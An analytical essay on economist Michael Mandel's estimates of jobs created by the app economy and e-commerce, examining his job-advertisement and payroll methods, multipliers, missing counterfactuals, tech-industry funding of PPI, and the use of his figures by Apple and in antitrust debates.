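# Michael Mandel on technology and jobs: the app economy, e-commerce and AI

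## Who Michael Mandel is and what the job counts are for

Michael Mandel is an American economist who estimates how many jobs new technologies create. He is chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2012 he has counted the jobs that depend on mobile apps, and since 2017 the jobs that online shopping has added in warehouses and delivery. He uses these counts to argue that technology creates more work than it destroys. Since 2025 he has made the same argument about artificial intelligence, including in a reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate many office jobs.

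### From BusinessWeek to PPI

Mandel was a journalist before he began counting jobs. After earning a doctorate at Harvard in 1985 and teaching at New York University for four years, he spent two decades at the magazine BusinessWeek, serving as its chief economist from 2001. He mentions more than 50 cover stories in his curriculum vitae. One of the last, "The GDP Mirage" of November 2009, criticized official statistics. He has since sat on two National Academy of Sciences panels, one on measuring innovation and one on measuring retail and e-commerce, so he is very familiar with the government data he complains about.

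In 2010 Mandel joined PPI and became president of South Mountain Economics, a consulting firm that specializes in emerging occupations and industries. The first app study came out under the consultancy's name, and most of the later ones under PPI's. By 2024 the series covered 18 countries, including Canada and Vietnam, plus Europe.

The Democratic Leadership Council, a group of centrist Democrats, founded the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in 1989. PPI says it began as "the intellectual home of the New Democrats", the wing of the party around Bill Clinton, and that it advocates policies that are "pro-worker, pro-business, and pro-innovation". It also advertises close ties to Democrats in Congress. So PPI does advocacy as well as research, and some of the legislators it tries to reach are deciding whether to regulate the companies Mandel's job papers cover.

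### The argument

Mandel's general argument has three steps, and he has now run it on apps, on e-commerce and on AI.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official employment figures, sorts payroll jobs by industry. If a chain of bookshops closes, retail employment falls and newspapers report it. New work is harder to see because it has no category of its own yet. Apple's *iOS app economy creates 300,000 new US jobs* (2020), a piece of company publicity, reports that H-E-B, a Texas supermarket company, launched a shopping app and then added more than 150 people to its digital team. Those workers most likely appear in the payroll figures as ordinary supermarket or head-office staff. When TechNet (2012), a political network of technology chief executives, released Mandel's first app study, it wrote that the BLS could not track so new a phenomenon. If that is right, people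 will see job losses before job gains.

Mandel argues that job gains exceed losses once the missing jobs are counted. His 2012 study put the number of US app jobs at about 466,000, up from zero in 2007, and a 2017 paper argued that e-commerce was adding more jobs than stores were losing.

The final step is the policy conclusion that government should not slow down a technology that is adding work. Mandel is open about this purpose. In his CV, he describes the app research as covering "the implications for regulation" and the e-commerce research as covering "what policymakers should know".

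The first step seems hard to dispute, but it establishes only that some jobs are missing from view. How many are missing depends on how well Mandel counts them. The policy step also assumes that a particular law would reduce those jobs, which a job count can't show. For example, a rule about how Amazon ranks products in its search results doesn't prohibit warehouses, so anyone making this argument against the rule has to explain how it would reduce warehouse jobs.

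### Gross jobs, net jobs and what would have happened anyway

Suppose a shopping app comes to a small town, and a researcher concludes from job advertisements that 100 people there now write or maintain the app. These are core jobs. The researcher then assumes that two more jobs go with each of them, say a salesperson in the same company and a cook at the lunch place next door. That assumed number, two, is the multiplier, and it brings the total to 300. All 300 are gross jobs, meaning they have some tie to the technology.

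Over the same years the town's shops cut 250 jobs. Subtract those and 50 net jobs remain.

But that subtraction assumes the app caused every lost shop job. If a factory closed in the same period, and 100 of the shop jobs would have gone anyway, then the app eliminated only 150 jobs, and the net gain rises to 150. The gains need the same adjustment. If 60 of the 100 programmers would otherwise have had programming jobs at the local bank, the app added only 40 core jobs, or 120 with the multiplier. Subtracting the 150 lost jobs leaves the town with 30 fewer jobs than it would have had without the app.

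Economists use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened in the town without the app. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing the town with similar towns that the app never reached. Without such an estimate, a net figure is only the difference between before and after the app arrived.

The multiplier can change the answer just as easily. If we assume one further job per core job instead of two in the simple subtraction, the gross count drops to 200 and the gain of 50 becomes a loss of 50, although nothing in the town has changed. Mandel assumes two further jobs per core job in his app counts, so the total is three times the number of core jobs, and two thirds of it comes from the assumption.

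Mandel does subtract losses in some of his work. In *California Tech-Ecommerce Jobs and Tax Revenues* (2021), a post on PPI's website, he set store retail in the state beside e-commerce, using BLS payroll data:

| California, thousands of jobs | 2015 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store retail | 1,611 | 1,475 | −136 |
| E-commerce industries | 207 | 372 | +164 |
| Both together | 1,819 | 1,847 | +28 |

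The 28,000 is a net figure of the simple kind, like the 50 in the invented town. It cannot tell us what e-commerce did to retail employment, because the period ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed stores and pushed shoppers online at the same time. (Mandel himself puts the fall in store jobs down to the pandemic.)

The same post also reports 1.7 million "net new jobs" in tech and e-commerce across the United States from 2015 to 2020. "Net" has a weaker meaning here than in the California table. The figure is the rise in employment in eight industries, and Mandel did not subtract jobs that those industries may have eliminated elsewhere.

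### Who pays for the counts and who uses them

TechNet sponsored the 2012 study and said so in the headline of its press release. TechNet's members are technology companies, and it promotes their growth and advocates policy on their behalf. Mandel and Judy Scherer followed up in October 2012 with *The Geography of the App Economy*. Mandel's CV lists both studies without naming a sponsor.

Apple has used the numbers most visibly. In September 2020 it announced that its App Store "ecosystem" supported over 2.1 million US jobs, and credited the estimate to Mandel at PPI in a footnote. Apple went on to claim 2.7 million US jobs in all, including a little over 90,000 direct employees and 450,000 jobs it attributed to its suppliers, so more than three quarters of the total came from Mandel's estimate. Apple also wrote in the headline that the app economy "creates" jobs, a stronger claim than a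 gross count can support.

PPI's general funding is harder to trace. Perez and Zelina (2019) reported in *Facebook, Google, Amazon are ramping up their secretive influence campaigns in D.C* that all three companies gave money to PPI in 2018 and that PPI did not publicly disclose its donors. The companies disclosed the donations but not the amounts. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* lists PPI among 58 groups that have taken money from all three, though not necessarily in the same year.

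More recent company documents point the same way. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists PPI among the organizations that received $10,000 or more from its public policy office that year. TechNet is on the list too. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) does not mention PPI by that name, but it does include the "Third Way Foundation". That is almost certainly PPI. ProPublica's *The Third Way Foundation Inc*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, shows Mandel as its chief economist, and Cause IQ's *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, gives the foundation's name as an alias. (The think tank called simply Third Way is a different organization, and Google lists it separately.)

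PPI took in $11.1 million in 2024, 87% of it from contributions, according to the filings. The summary that ProPublica publishes doesn't name donors, so outsiders can't tell from these documents what share came from technology companies.

A place on these lists is also limited evidence of a recipient's views. Amazon's list has several hundred entries, including the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that backed the antitrust bill Mandel has campaigned against. Amazon writes that it may not agree with everything recipients say, but believes its support "will help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests".

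The closest Mandel came to a statement on independence was in June 2021, about a different product, PPI's annual "Investment Heroes" ranking of companies by how much they invest in the United States. Amazon came first that year and promoted the result in a press release that quoted Mandel as PPI's chief economic strategist. According to The Federalist's *How Amazon Used Politico Playbook To Trumpet An Award* (2021), when Bloomberg asked about funding, Mandel acknowledged "general funding from some of the companies on the heroes list" but said the method used only public data and a consistent procedure that others could replicate. The Federalist, a conservative magazine that was attacking the arrangement, conceded that this was "probably true".

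This is a decent answer, but a partial one. Sponsorship doesn't refute a method, but it is a reason to check it. Anyone can download the BLS payroll data behind the California table and redo the sums, but a replicable method can still contain a generous assumption. If a sponsor's interests had any influence, it would most likely be on decisions made before the arithmetic, such as which jobs count as app jobs or how big the multiplier should be, so those decisions are the ones to check. Mandel has also led research funded from outside the industry, including work under a Sloan Foundation grant on the economic measurement of new industries.

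### The counts in the fight over antitrust

Mandel published the California post on June 22, 2021, as the House Judiciary Committee was taking up a group of antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. A copy went into the record of the committee's meeting that month.

In it he disputes an argument for breaking up or restraining the giants, which is that they stunt everything beneath them, like tall trees that block the sunlight. He reasons that jobs and incomes across tech and e-commerce would then be growing weakly, but those industries added 1.7 million jobs in five years while the private sector as a whole lost 360,000. He concludes that common sense calls for "regulatory prudence".

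This test is better than quoting a big number because the figures could have shown the opposite. Its weakness is that the total includes the largest companies. Mandel notes that Amazon alone employed more than 153,000 people in California at the end of 2020, and his table shows 372,000 jobs in the state's e-commerce industries that year. Some of Amazon's workers, such as those who stock shelves at Whole Foods, don't belong in those industries, but the company is clearly a big part of what he is measuring. Finding out whether smaller companies have room to grow would require growth figures that exclude the largest ones. Even then, a sector that grew quickly might have grown faster with more competition.

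The Senate debate centered on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals but never became law. When the Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled the bill for a vote in January 2022, Mandel issued a statement, which PPI published as *PPI's Dr. Michael Mandel* (2022), warning that it would hurt "American middle-class jobs".

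Four years later Mandel thought it might be coming back. In the post *Misguided Tech Legislation is Still a Bad Idea* (January 7, 2026), he reported that employment in the "info/tech sector", including e-commerce, had risen by almost 900,000 since 2019 despite the latest layoffs. This 11.6% increase was more than double the rate in the rest of the private sector. He compared this with the European Union, which did pass a law of this kind, the Digital Markets Act, and called the contrast "a type of natural experiment". Europe's information and communication sector was growing at only 1% a year, against 7.5% for its American counterpart, and only six of the top 50 AI startups were European.

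Unlike the job figure alone, the comparison with Europe is at least an attempt at a counterfactual, but I doubt it is strong evidence.

The job figure alone does not show what would have happened without the Act. Mandel at least tries to address this by comparing the United States with Europe. But Europe trailed the United States in technology long before the Act, and he gives no European figures from before it took effect, so readers cannot tell whether the gap widened afterwards.

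Mandel's definition of the sector has also changed. In 2021 he counted computer manufacturing and left out most of the media. His 2026 growth figures leave out computer manufacturing and cover the whole official information sector, including film studios, broadcasters and newspapers. Both definitions are defensible, but they differ too much for the numbers from the two posts to form a single trend. In the 2026 post, Mandel also grants that "some form of AI regulation is appropriate", but he doesn't specify which.

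## App economy jobs estimated from job advertisements

There was no official figure for app economy jobs, so Mandel counted job advertisements that asked for app skills and used that count to estimate how many people already held such jobs.

### The 2012 estimate

Joshua Wright, an editor at the labor-data firm EMSI, described Mandel's calculation in New Geography's *Measuring the Impact of Apple and the App Economy*. Mandel searched 90 days of online advertisements in a database kept by the Conference Board, a business research group, for keywords such as "Android", "iPhone" and "Facebook API". Excluding duplicates, he found 44,400 advertisements for technical workers with app skills.

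Employers advertise only some of their jobs at any one time, so Mandel used the ratio of jobs to advertisements across all tech work to estimate the number of app jobs. At the end of 2011 the United States had about 3.5 million tech jobs (computer and mathematical occupations), and employers had posted 952,000 tech advertisements. Mandel settled on roughly 3.5 jobs for each app advertisement.

| Step | Calculation | Jobs |
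|---|---|---|
| Core jobs | 44,400 advertisements × 3.5 | 155,400 |
| Indirect jobs | one per core job | 155,400 |
| Spillover jobs | one per two core or indirect jobs | 155,400 |
| Total | | 466,200 |

TechNet published the total as 466,000. Only the first row comes from the advertisements. Mandel based the second on a sample of independent app companies and the third on earlier research about local spending. He told the Associated Press that he thought the calculation was conservative, as Liedtke (2012) reported in *Looking for work?*

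The total is quite sensitive to the ratio of jobs to advertisements. A ratio of 3.0 lowers it to about 400,000, while the unrounded ratio (3.5 million divided by 952,000, or almost 3.7) raises it to about 490,000. Any of these figures would support the claim that a sizable new line of work had appeared within about four years, but the estimate is too rough for the third digit of "466,000" to mean much.

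Wright also doubted that the advertisements were a reliable measure of jobs. A different 90-day period might have produced a different count, and some employers post advertisements to collect résumés for jobs they don't intend to fill. Mandel defended the method by saying that, in the four years of data he had looked at, tech jobs and tech advertisements tended to move together except in unusual periods such as 2009.

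I think this objection does less damage than it seems to, because the calculation can be rearranged:

core app jobs = all tech jobs × (app advertisements ÷ all tech advertisements)

In late 2011, 4.7% of tech advertisements contained an app keyword, and Mandel in effect assumed that about the same share of tech workers had app jobs. Even if half of all tech advertisements were fake, the share would stay the same as long as fakes were equally common among app advertisements. Seasonal swings cancel out in the same way. The estimate depends much more on whether a field's share of advertisements matches its share of jobs.

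### The standardized method of 2016

Mandel rebuilt the procedure so that he could use it in many countries, and described it in *App Economy–methodology and references (Part 3)* (2016). It has seven steps:

1. Search the job site Indeed for advertisements containing "iOS", "Android", "Blackberry", "Windows phone", "Windows mobile" or "app".
2. Read a sample by hand, estimate what share are really for app workers, and scale the count down accordingly.
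3. Count the advertisements for all IT jobs and compare them with official BLS employment in those occupations.
4. Apply the resulting ratio to the app advertisements to get core jobs.
5. Add two further jobs for every core job.
6. Work out what share of the advertisements mention each operating system, and apply those shares to the total.
7. Repeat the estimate for each state.

The hand check matters a lot because "app" is a common word. Mandel gives the example of an advertisement for a truck driver who can use an app. Some staffing agencies put the word in the standard text of every advertisement. Neither this post nor the longer appendix to Mandel's *U.S. App Economy Update* (2017) gives the share of advertisements that passed the check.

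In step 4, Mandel assumes that app jobs have the same ratio of advertisements to employment as IT jobs in general. He calls this "the key step in the estimation process". There is good reason to doubt the assumption, because growing fields advertise more.

Suppose a city has 1,000 programmers who maintain bank software, and the banks advertise 100 jobs, mostly to replace people who leave. The city also has 100 app developers, whose employers are expanding and advertise 50 jobs. Together, the two groups have 1,100 jobs and 150 advertisements, or about 7.3 jobs per advertisement. Applying that ratio to the 50 app advertisements gives an estimate of 367 app developers, almost four times the real number.

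Such an error would be largest when apps were newest. It could also run the other way if, for instance, app companies fill more of their jobs through personal contacts. Mandel notes that the benchmark ratio allows for openings that employers never post, but it does so only on average across IT jobs. He also acknowledges in the 2017 appendix that the ratio varies between broad occupations. For registered nurses it was about one advertisement for every eight jobs, compared with one for every nine in tech.

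The most direct test would be to ask a sample of IT workers whether they work on apps. Mandel published a weaker one. In *A Low-Cost and Flexible Approach for Tracking Jobs and Economic Activity*, Scherer and Mandel (2015) compared IT advertisements with official IT employment across US states and found similar distributions. This is decent evidence that advertisements show where IT jobs are, but it is little evidence of how many of those jobs involve apps, because the comparison doesn't separate app workers from other IT workers.

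In the same paper, Mandel and Scherer estimated the number of "big data" jobs in the United Kingdom with two different sets of keywords. One set gave 203,000 jobs and the other 119,000, as Mandel reported in Nesta's *How to track innovative jobs in real time*. If the choice of keywords can change an estimate that much, the list of app keywords deserves as much attention as the multiplier.

Wright also objected that a software developer might spend 30% of the workday on apps, or build one app over a few months and move on. INSEAD Knowledge's *Would you buy an iPhone because Apple creates American jobs* went further and stated that most app developers don't work on apps full time. Mandel's method does not adjust for this, because it counts any job that requires app skills, however many hours they take up. A developer who spends 30% of the day on apps therefore counts as one core job and adds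 two more jobs to the estimate.

### The US series

*U.S. App Economy Update, 2022* (Mandel and Shapiro, 2022) lists every U.S. estimate up to that year. Core jobs are a third of each total because every estimate uses the same multiplier.

| Date of estimate | Total (thousands) | Core jobs (thousands) | Source of advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | 466 | 155 | Conference Board |
| April 2012 | 519 | 173 | Conference Board |
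| June 2013 | 752 | 251 | Conference Board |
| December 2015 | 1,660 | 553 | Indeed |
| December 2016 | 1,729 | 576 | Indeed |
| April 2019 | 2,246 | 749 | Indeed |
| August 2020 | 2,520 | 840 | Indeed |
| January 2022 | 2,564 | 855 | Indeed |

The largest increase came between June 2013 and December 2015, when the estimate more than doubled. Between those dates, Mandel changed the database and replaced a long list of keywords with six. He had called the June 2013 figure preliminary in *752,000 App Economy jobs on the 5th anniversary of the App Store* (2013).

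The ratio also changed, from about 3.5 jobs per advertisement in 2011 to about nine in 2015. Mandel calculated each ratio for its own database, so the change isn't a mistake in itself, but it makes the growth hard to interpret. At nine jobs per advertisement, 553,000 core jobs correspond to roughly 61,000 advertisements, less than 40% more than the 44,400 in 2011, while the estimate of core jobs more than tripled. Running both databases for the same month would have shown how much of the increase was real, but neither the 2016 description of the method nor the 2017 update includes such a comparison.

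In the 2017 update, Mandel warns that when Indeed starts collecting from another job board, the count can rise even if the labor market hasn't changed. He therefore used a separate Indeed series, designed to be consistent over time, to measure the change from December 2015 to December 2016, and found growth of 4%.

Yet in that report Mandel highlights a growth rate of 30% a year since 2011. He compares it with 4.9% a year for computer and mathematical occupations and concludes that the app economy is among the most dynamic parts of the economy. The 30% rate covers a period in which he changed databases. In the one year he measured consistently, app jobs grew at about the same pace as computer jobs generally.

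Later growth was faster. In *U.S. App Economy Jobs Update, 2019*, Mandel reported annual growth of 12% since the end of 2016, compared with 6.7% for computer and mathematical jobs over three years, though he had made "small technical adjustments" to the method in the meantime. The total then rose another 12% by August 2020, during the pandemic. In *U.S. App Economy Update August 2020*, the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) attributes this partly to rising employment in computer occupations. Under the formula, the estimate rises with IT employment even if employers ask for app skills no more often than before. In the same report, PPI concedes that the method is "not as reliable as direct job counts".

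The total number of app economy jobs grew only 1.7% between August 2020 and January 2022, as Skinner noted in an article for the innovation-policy group SSTI. The state estimates changed far more because Mandel and Shapiro introduced a new way of allocating remote jobs. California's estimate fell from 531,000 to 408,000, but they warn readers not to compare the two figures.

The January 2022 figure appears to be the latest for the United States. The US series therefore ends before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and can't show how AI coding tools have affected app work. Mandel and PPI colleagues have published more recent counts for other countries, including Canada, Argentina and Mexico, and *An Update on EU App Economy Jobs* (Mandel 2026) covers the European Union.

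### The claim about 20% of job growth

Mandel and Shapiro also conclude that the app economy contributed about 20% of US job growth from July 2008, when Apple opened the App Store, to early 2022. App economy jobs went from zero to 2.564 million in that period. Mandel and Shapiro divide that number by the roughly 13 million jobs that US employers added.

The division is correct, but it compares a gross total, the 2.564 million, with a net change, the 13 million. If a web developer learned to build iPhone apps in 2010 and stayed in the same job, that job counts as new.

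Their own table shows that this fraction can be meaningless when total employment has fallen or grown little. By November 2011 the country had 4.8 million fewer payroll jobs than in July 2008, so the same method would put the app economy's contribution to job growth at about minus 10%. In August 2020, after the pandemic layoffs, total employment was only 3.2 million above its 2008 level, so the app economy would account for 79% of job growth.

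In 2020 PPI put the contribution at 16%, using February 2020 as the end date to avoid the pandemic. By January 2022 the estimated number of app jobs had grown by only 6%, but the contribution had risen to 20%, largely because the economy as a whole had fewer jobs than before the pandemic.

Without the multiplier, the estimate falls to about 855,000 core jobs, or 6.6% of the net increase. That is still a lot for one group of occupations, and it is closer to what the advertisements can support. But the percentage still divides a gross number by a net one, so it isn't a share of job growth either.

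### Apple's totals

Apple used Mandel's estimate within a month. In March 2012 it published a study claiming that it had "created or supported" 514,000 US jobs. According to New Geography, these were 47,000 Apple employees, 257,000 jobs at suppliers and other companies, and 210,000 jobs in the app economy. Analysis Group, the consulting firm that prepared the study, got the app economy figure by multiplying Mandel's 466,000 by 45%, the share of app job advertisements that it tied to the iPhone and iOS.

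Apple's count treats spillover jobs, which depend on workers' spending in places like grocery stores and restaurants, somewhat inconsistently. Analysis Group left 187,000 of these jobs out of the supplier figure, but Mandel's total includes jobs of this kind, so about 70,000 of them entered Apple's count through the app figure.

Mandel objected to this use of his number. In a New York Times interview quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *As Boom Lures App Creators, Tough Part Is Making a Living* (2012), he said that breaking down the data by company was problematic, because someone who writes an Apple app one day will write an Android app the next. Adding up the figures from every company's study would count the same people several times.

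He nevertheless made splitting the estimates by operating system a regular part of the method in 2016. The published splits come with a warning that they overlap. For January 2022, Mandel and Shapiro assign 2.225 million jobs to Apple's system and 2.065 million to Android, out of 2.564 million in all, so at least 1.7 million jobs must be counted in both. If Apple's system had never existed, many of the developers in those jobs might have written for Android instead.

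In January 2016 Apple claimed 1.9 million US jobs, of which 1.4 million came from Mandel's estimate. An NZ Herald article explained that Mandel had estimated about 553,000 core jobs, tripled them to 1.66 million, and assigned 87% of the result to Apple's system. Only about 481,000 of Apple's app jobs were core jobs. The other 963,000 were indirect and spillover jobs, which could include jobs at dry cleaners and restaurants. The article accepted the claim as true, but not in the sense most readers would expect.

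At least one newspaper misread the figure of 1.9 million jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute's post *Wall Street Journal* (2016) reproduces a passage reporting that nearly three quarters of them were for "app creators, software engineers and entrepreneurs". The real share was about a quarter. Apple's wording mentioned supporting jobs, but at the end of a long sentence that began with the app creators. The Journal also reported that Apple had partly sponsored the research.

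### The multiplier and the missing counterfactual

Mandel usually replies to questions about the multiplier by saying that it is low, which is reasonable for the spillover part. In the 2017 update, he cites studies in which each job in the car industry supports 3.7 others and each job in software publishing supports 3.3, while he assumes two. He also cites Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland's *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019) for his spillover assumption, an Upjohn Institute policy brief that he considers consistent with his low figure.

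A low multiplier can still produce a high total if it is applied to enough jobs. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, uses a much higher multiplier of five additional local jobs for each job at an average high-tech company. Yet he thought Apple's total of 514,000 was too high and estimated 300,000 to 400,000, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How Many U.S. Jobs Does Apple Really Create?* (2012). His estimate is lower because he starts with the 47,000 people on Apple's payroll, whereas Apple's total also includes hundreds of thousands of people at other companies.

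The assumption about indirect jobs looks weaker to me than the one about spillovers. Mandel and Shapiro justify it with BLS data showing that computer occupations make up 46% of employment in the software industry and 52% in computer systems design. One supporting worker per technical worker is about right for those industries, but many of the employers they list are in other industries, such as Bank of America, Eli Lilly and the University of Colorado Health. A hospital system that hires an app developer already has accountants and a personnel office, and I see little reason it would need one more non-technical employee for each developer.

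David Autor, an economist at MIT, made a more basic objection to Apple's 2012 study, and it applies equally to the estimate that Apple borrowed. In an email quoted by Wingfield in *Apple's job creation data spurs an economic debate*, Autor called the "entire business of claiming 'direct and indirect' job creation" disreputable, because most of the workers would have had jobs elsewhere if Apple had not existed. Changing the multiplier would not resolve this objection. Reducing it from two to one would remove some cooks and dry cleaners from the total, but the total would still include every programmer who would otherwise have been programming something else.

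Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at Wharton, applied the same reasoning to customers. Without the iPad, people would probably have spent the $500 on something else, and that spending would also have supported jobs, perhaps more or fewer. Cappelli thought companies had a stronger case when they measured their effect on a region. A state gains when an employer moves in from another state, but the country may gain nothing. This is a problem for Mandel's estimate of spillover jobs, because he supports it with research on local multipliers but adds up the jobs for the whole country.

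The best reply Mandel could make to Autor is that app makers were hiring during a deep slump. He told the Associated Press that they were adding jobs even when unemployment reached 10% in late 2009. Some of the people they hired, and some of the cooks who served them lunch, would probably have been out of work otherwise. So Autor's objection is weaker for the 466,000 jobs of 2011 than for the 2.564 million of 2022, when far fewer people were looking for work. Autor also allowed that Apple's workers might have been less well paid or less satisfied in other jobs. Better pay would be a real benefit of the app economy, but showing it would require data on what the same people earned before and after moving into app work.

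## E-commerce jobs estimated from payroll statistics

Mandel could count e-commerce jobs without job advertisements because official payroll figures already included these workers, though they were difficult to identify.

### Counting the fulfillment centers

The BLS classifies each workplace by its main activity, regardless of which company owns it. Most fulfillment centers, where workers pick and pack individual online orders, therefore count as warehousing, while the central offices of online retailers usually count as "electronic shopping". Mandel illustrates the confusion with Kentucky, according to a New York Times column that BusinessMirror reprinted in 2017. Amazon said it had 12,000 employees there, but the BLS reported only 2,640 e-commerce workers in the state, against more than 23,000 in general warehousing.

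In *How Ecommerce Creates Jobs and Reduces Income Inequality*, Mandel (2017) credited e-commerce with all the growth in warehouse jobs since December 2007, the last peak before the recession. He added the growth in electronic shopping employment and compared the total with the change in store retail employment. He made the comparison in both number of employees and full-time equivalents (FTE), meaning total weekly hours divided by 40.

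| Change, December 2007 to June 2017 (thousands) | Employees | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | +273 | +274 |
| Electronic shopping | +133 | +126 |
| E-commerce total | +405 | +401 |
| Stores | +159 | −140 |
| Stores and e-commerce | +564 | +261 |

Stores had 159,000 more employees in 2017 than in 2007, but employees worked fewer hours on average, so the loss of 140,000 appears only in the FTE figures. Mandel thought the FTE figure more accurate, although it was less favorable to his argument because it cut the net gain by more than half. He used a three-month average because hours data are noisy. In the Times column, he put store losses up to May 2017 at only 76,000.

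John Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, told the Times he was "highly dubious" of the warehouse assumption, and the columnist thought it might be good but was impossible to verify. Mandel had some evidence for it. Warehouse employment in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, jumped when Amazon opened a center there in 2015, and he found the same pattern in other counties. Warehouse construction had fallen 65% after 2007, and he saw little reason for ordinary retailers to build more. He conceded that some of the growth might be unrelated to e-commerce, but thought it equally likely that the BLS was counting some fulfillment jobs under stores or temp agencies.

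The assumption has little effect on whether there was a net gain in jobs. Electronic shopping alone added 126,000 FTE jobs, so only 14,000 warehouse jobs, about 5% of the warehouse growth, would have to come from e-commerce to offset the 140,000 jobs that stores lost. If half of the warehouse growth came from e-commerce, the net gain would still be 123,000 jobs.

### The missing counterfactual

A much bigger problem is that Mandel compares 2017 with 2007, and not with what 2017 would have looked like without e-commerce.

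In 2016 store employees worked 471 million hours a week, equivalent to about 11.8 million full-time jobs. The net gain of 261,000 jobs is 2.2% of that. So e-commerce reduced employment in the sector if, without online competition, store employment would have grown by more than 2.2% over nine and a half years and warehouse employment would not have grown.

Total private-sector hours grew 5.3% from 2007 to 2016. If store hours had grown at the same rate without e-commerce, stores would have added more than 600,000 full-time-equivalent jobs, and the net effect of e-commerce would be a loss of more than 350,000.

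Mandel points out, however, that real spending on consumer goods grew only 24% between 2006 and 2016, compared with 61% in the ten years before. Stores may have expanded too much during the boom. If so, some of the 140,000 jobs would have disappeared anyway, and e-commerce's net contribution to employment is larger than if it had caused all the losses. Both explanations fit the table equally well.

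### Paid work in place of shopping time

Mandel argues that online retailers can be efficient and still employ more people than the stores they replace, because they take over much of the work that store customers do unpaid, such as driving to the mall, finding the shirt, queuing and driving home. In 2016, Americans aged 15 and over each spent about 4.55 hours a week on shopping and related travel, or almost 1.2 billion hours a week in total. All paid work in retail, wholesale, transportation and warehousing came to 950 million hours a week.

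Mandel illustrates the shift with a household that takes two hours to buy a shirt. Thirty such trips take 60 unpaid hours. Suppose a fulfillment center worker can prepare 30 orders in one hour and a driver can deliver them in five. Six paid hours then replace 60 unpaid ones, a ratio of 10, which he calls β. Moving the work out of the household makes economic sense when

V > N + W/β

where V is the value a household puts on an hour of its time, W is the hourly wage of e-commerce workers, and N is the cost other than labor (trucks, buildings, software) of replacing one household hour.

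At a hypothetical wage of $18, with a β of 10 and $3 of other costs, saving an hour costs $3 + $1.80 = $4.80. Anyone who values an hour at more than that would gain by ordering online. If β were only 2, the cost would be $12 and many people would still drive to the mall.

The condition explains why people shop online, but it doesn't show that paid employment rises, because it leaves out the store's own staff. If a shop uses 15 minutes of paid work to sell a shirt, selling 30 shirts takes 7.5 paid hours, and replacing that with six hours of picking and driving cuts paid work by 1.5 hours. If each shirt takes ten minutes, the shop uses only five hours, so the same switch adds an hour. A higher β could also raise or lower paid employment, since it makes ordering online more attractive but leaves less paid work in each order.

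To estimate how much time households had saved, Mandel compared the fall in weekly shopping time between 2006–07 and 2015–16, which was 5.1%, with the fall in stores' share of retail sales, which was 4.8%. He took the similarity as a sign that e-commerce had cut shopping time by about 5%, or 64 million hours a week, the equivalent of 1.6 million full-time jobs. In a footnote, he warned that other methods "give a wide array of different answers".

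The warning is justified. Shopping time rose slightly after 2011, even though e-commerce kept growing, and Mandel attributes this to higher consumer spending. If so, the collapse in spending during the recession probably explains part of the earlier fall. In *How Ecommerce Creates Jobs for American Workers*, Mandel (2020) estimated a saving of 10 billion hours a year for 2018, about three times the earlier figure. This time he excluded groceries and gasoline and attributed the whole decline since 2007 to e-commerce, qualifying the claim with "presumably".

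The illustration doesn't match the job count very well either. At a β of 10, replacing 64 million household hours takes 6.4 million paid hours, or 160,000 FTE jobs, well short of the 401,000 Mandel counted. The driver works five of the six paid hours in his example, but the 2017 count includes no delivery workers. He added couriers in 2020 and found that retail, warehousing and couriers together had gained 900,000 jobs between December 2007 and January 2020.

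The economist Arnold Kling drew a less cheerful conclusion from similar figures that Mandel published in the Wall Street Journal. Over the two years to the third quarter of 2017, stores lost 123,000 FTE jobs while e-commerce and local delivery gained 236,000. Kling wrote that, taken at face value, this means retail is getting much less efficient, since it takes more labor to get goods to consumers. He suspected that the new businesses were hiring before the old ones had given up, and that a bust would follow. He also considered the household-time explanation, but his instinct was that it didn't account for all the new jobs.

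Mandel responds that official productivity figures ignore unpaid work. Private-sector hours rose by 212 million a week, or 5.3%, from 2007 to 2016. Subtracting the 64 million hours a week that households saved reduces the increase to 3.7%, so he concludes that the official figures understate productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

A simpler reply doesn't depend on the 64 million. Total employment can rise even as the number of workers per sale falls. Paid hours in retail and warehousing rose only about 1.7% from 2007 to 2016, while real spending on consumer goods rose 24% between 2006 and 2016, so labor per unit of goods fell by nearly a fifth. This answers the charge of inefficiency against Mandel, but it also suggests a rival to his theory, because people buying more things would raise employment even if nobody had saved any shopping time.

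### What happened where fulfillment centers opened

Chava, Oettl and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Destruction?*, tried to estimate the counterfactual that Mandel's table lacks. They studied 39 fulfillment centers that a large online retailer opened after 2009. Counties that attract these centers tend to be denser and richer than others, among other differences, so the researchers compared them with counties where the company opened a center later. If store workers' incomes fell just after a center opened, but had not yet fallen in the counties still without one, the center is the likely cause.

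They found that the income of retail workers in the county fell 2.4%. Hourly workers lost about $825 a year, mostly because stores cut their hours rather than their hourly wages. Sales at existing stores dropped 4% and employment dropped 2.1%, or 36 workers for every 100 stores. Stores also became more likely to close. The effects disappeared beyond 100 miles.

This is good evidence that e-commerce takes work away from stores, and because so much of the loss is in hours, it supports Mandel's decision to count FTE jobs. It is less clear whether the warehouse creates enough jobs to make up for the loss. *The Effect of E-commerce Expansion on Local Retail* (NBER, 2022), a summary of the working-paper version, reports that the host county lost about 938 retail jobs per quarter and gained 256 in transportation and warehousing and 143 in restaurants. That would be a net loss of 539 jobs per quarter,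 a serious problem for Mandel.

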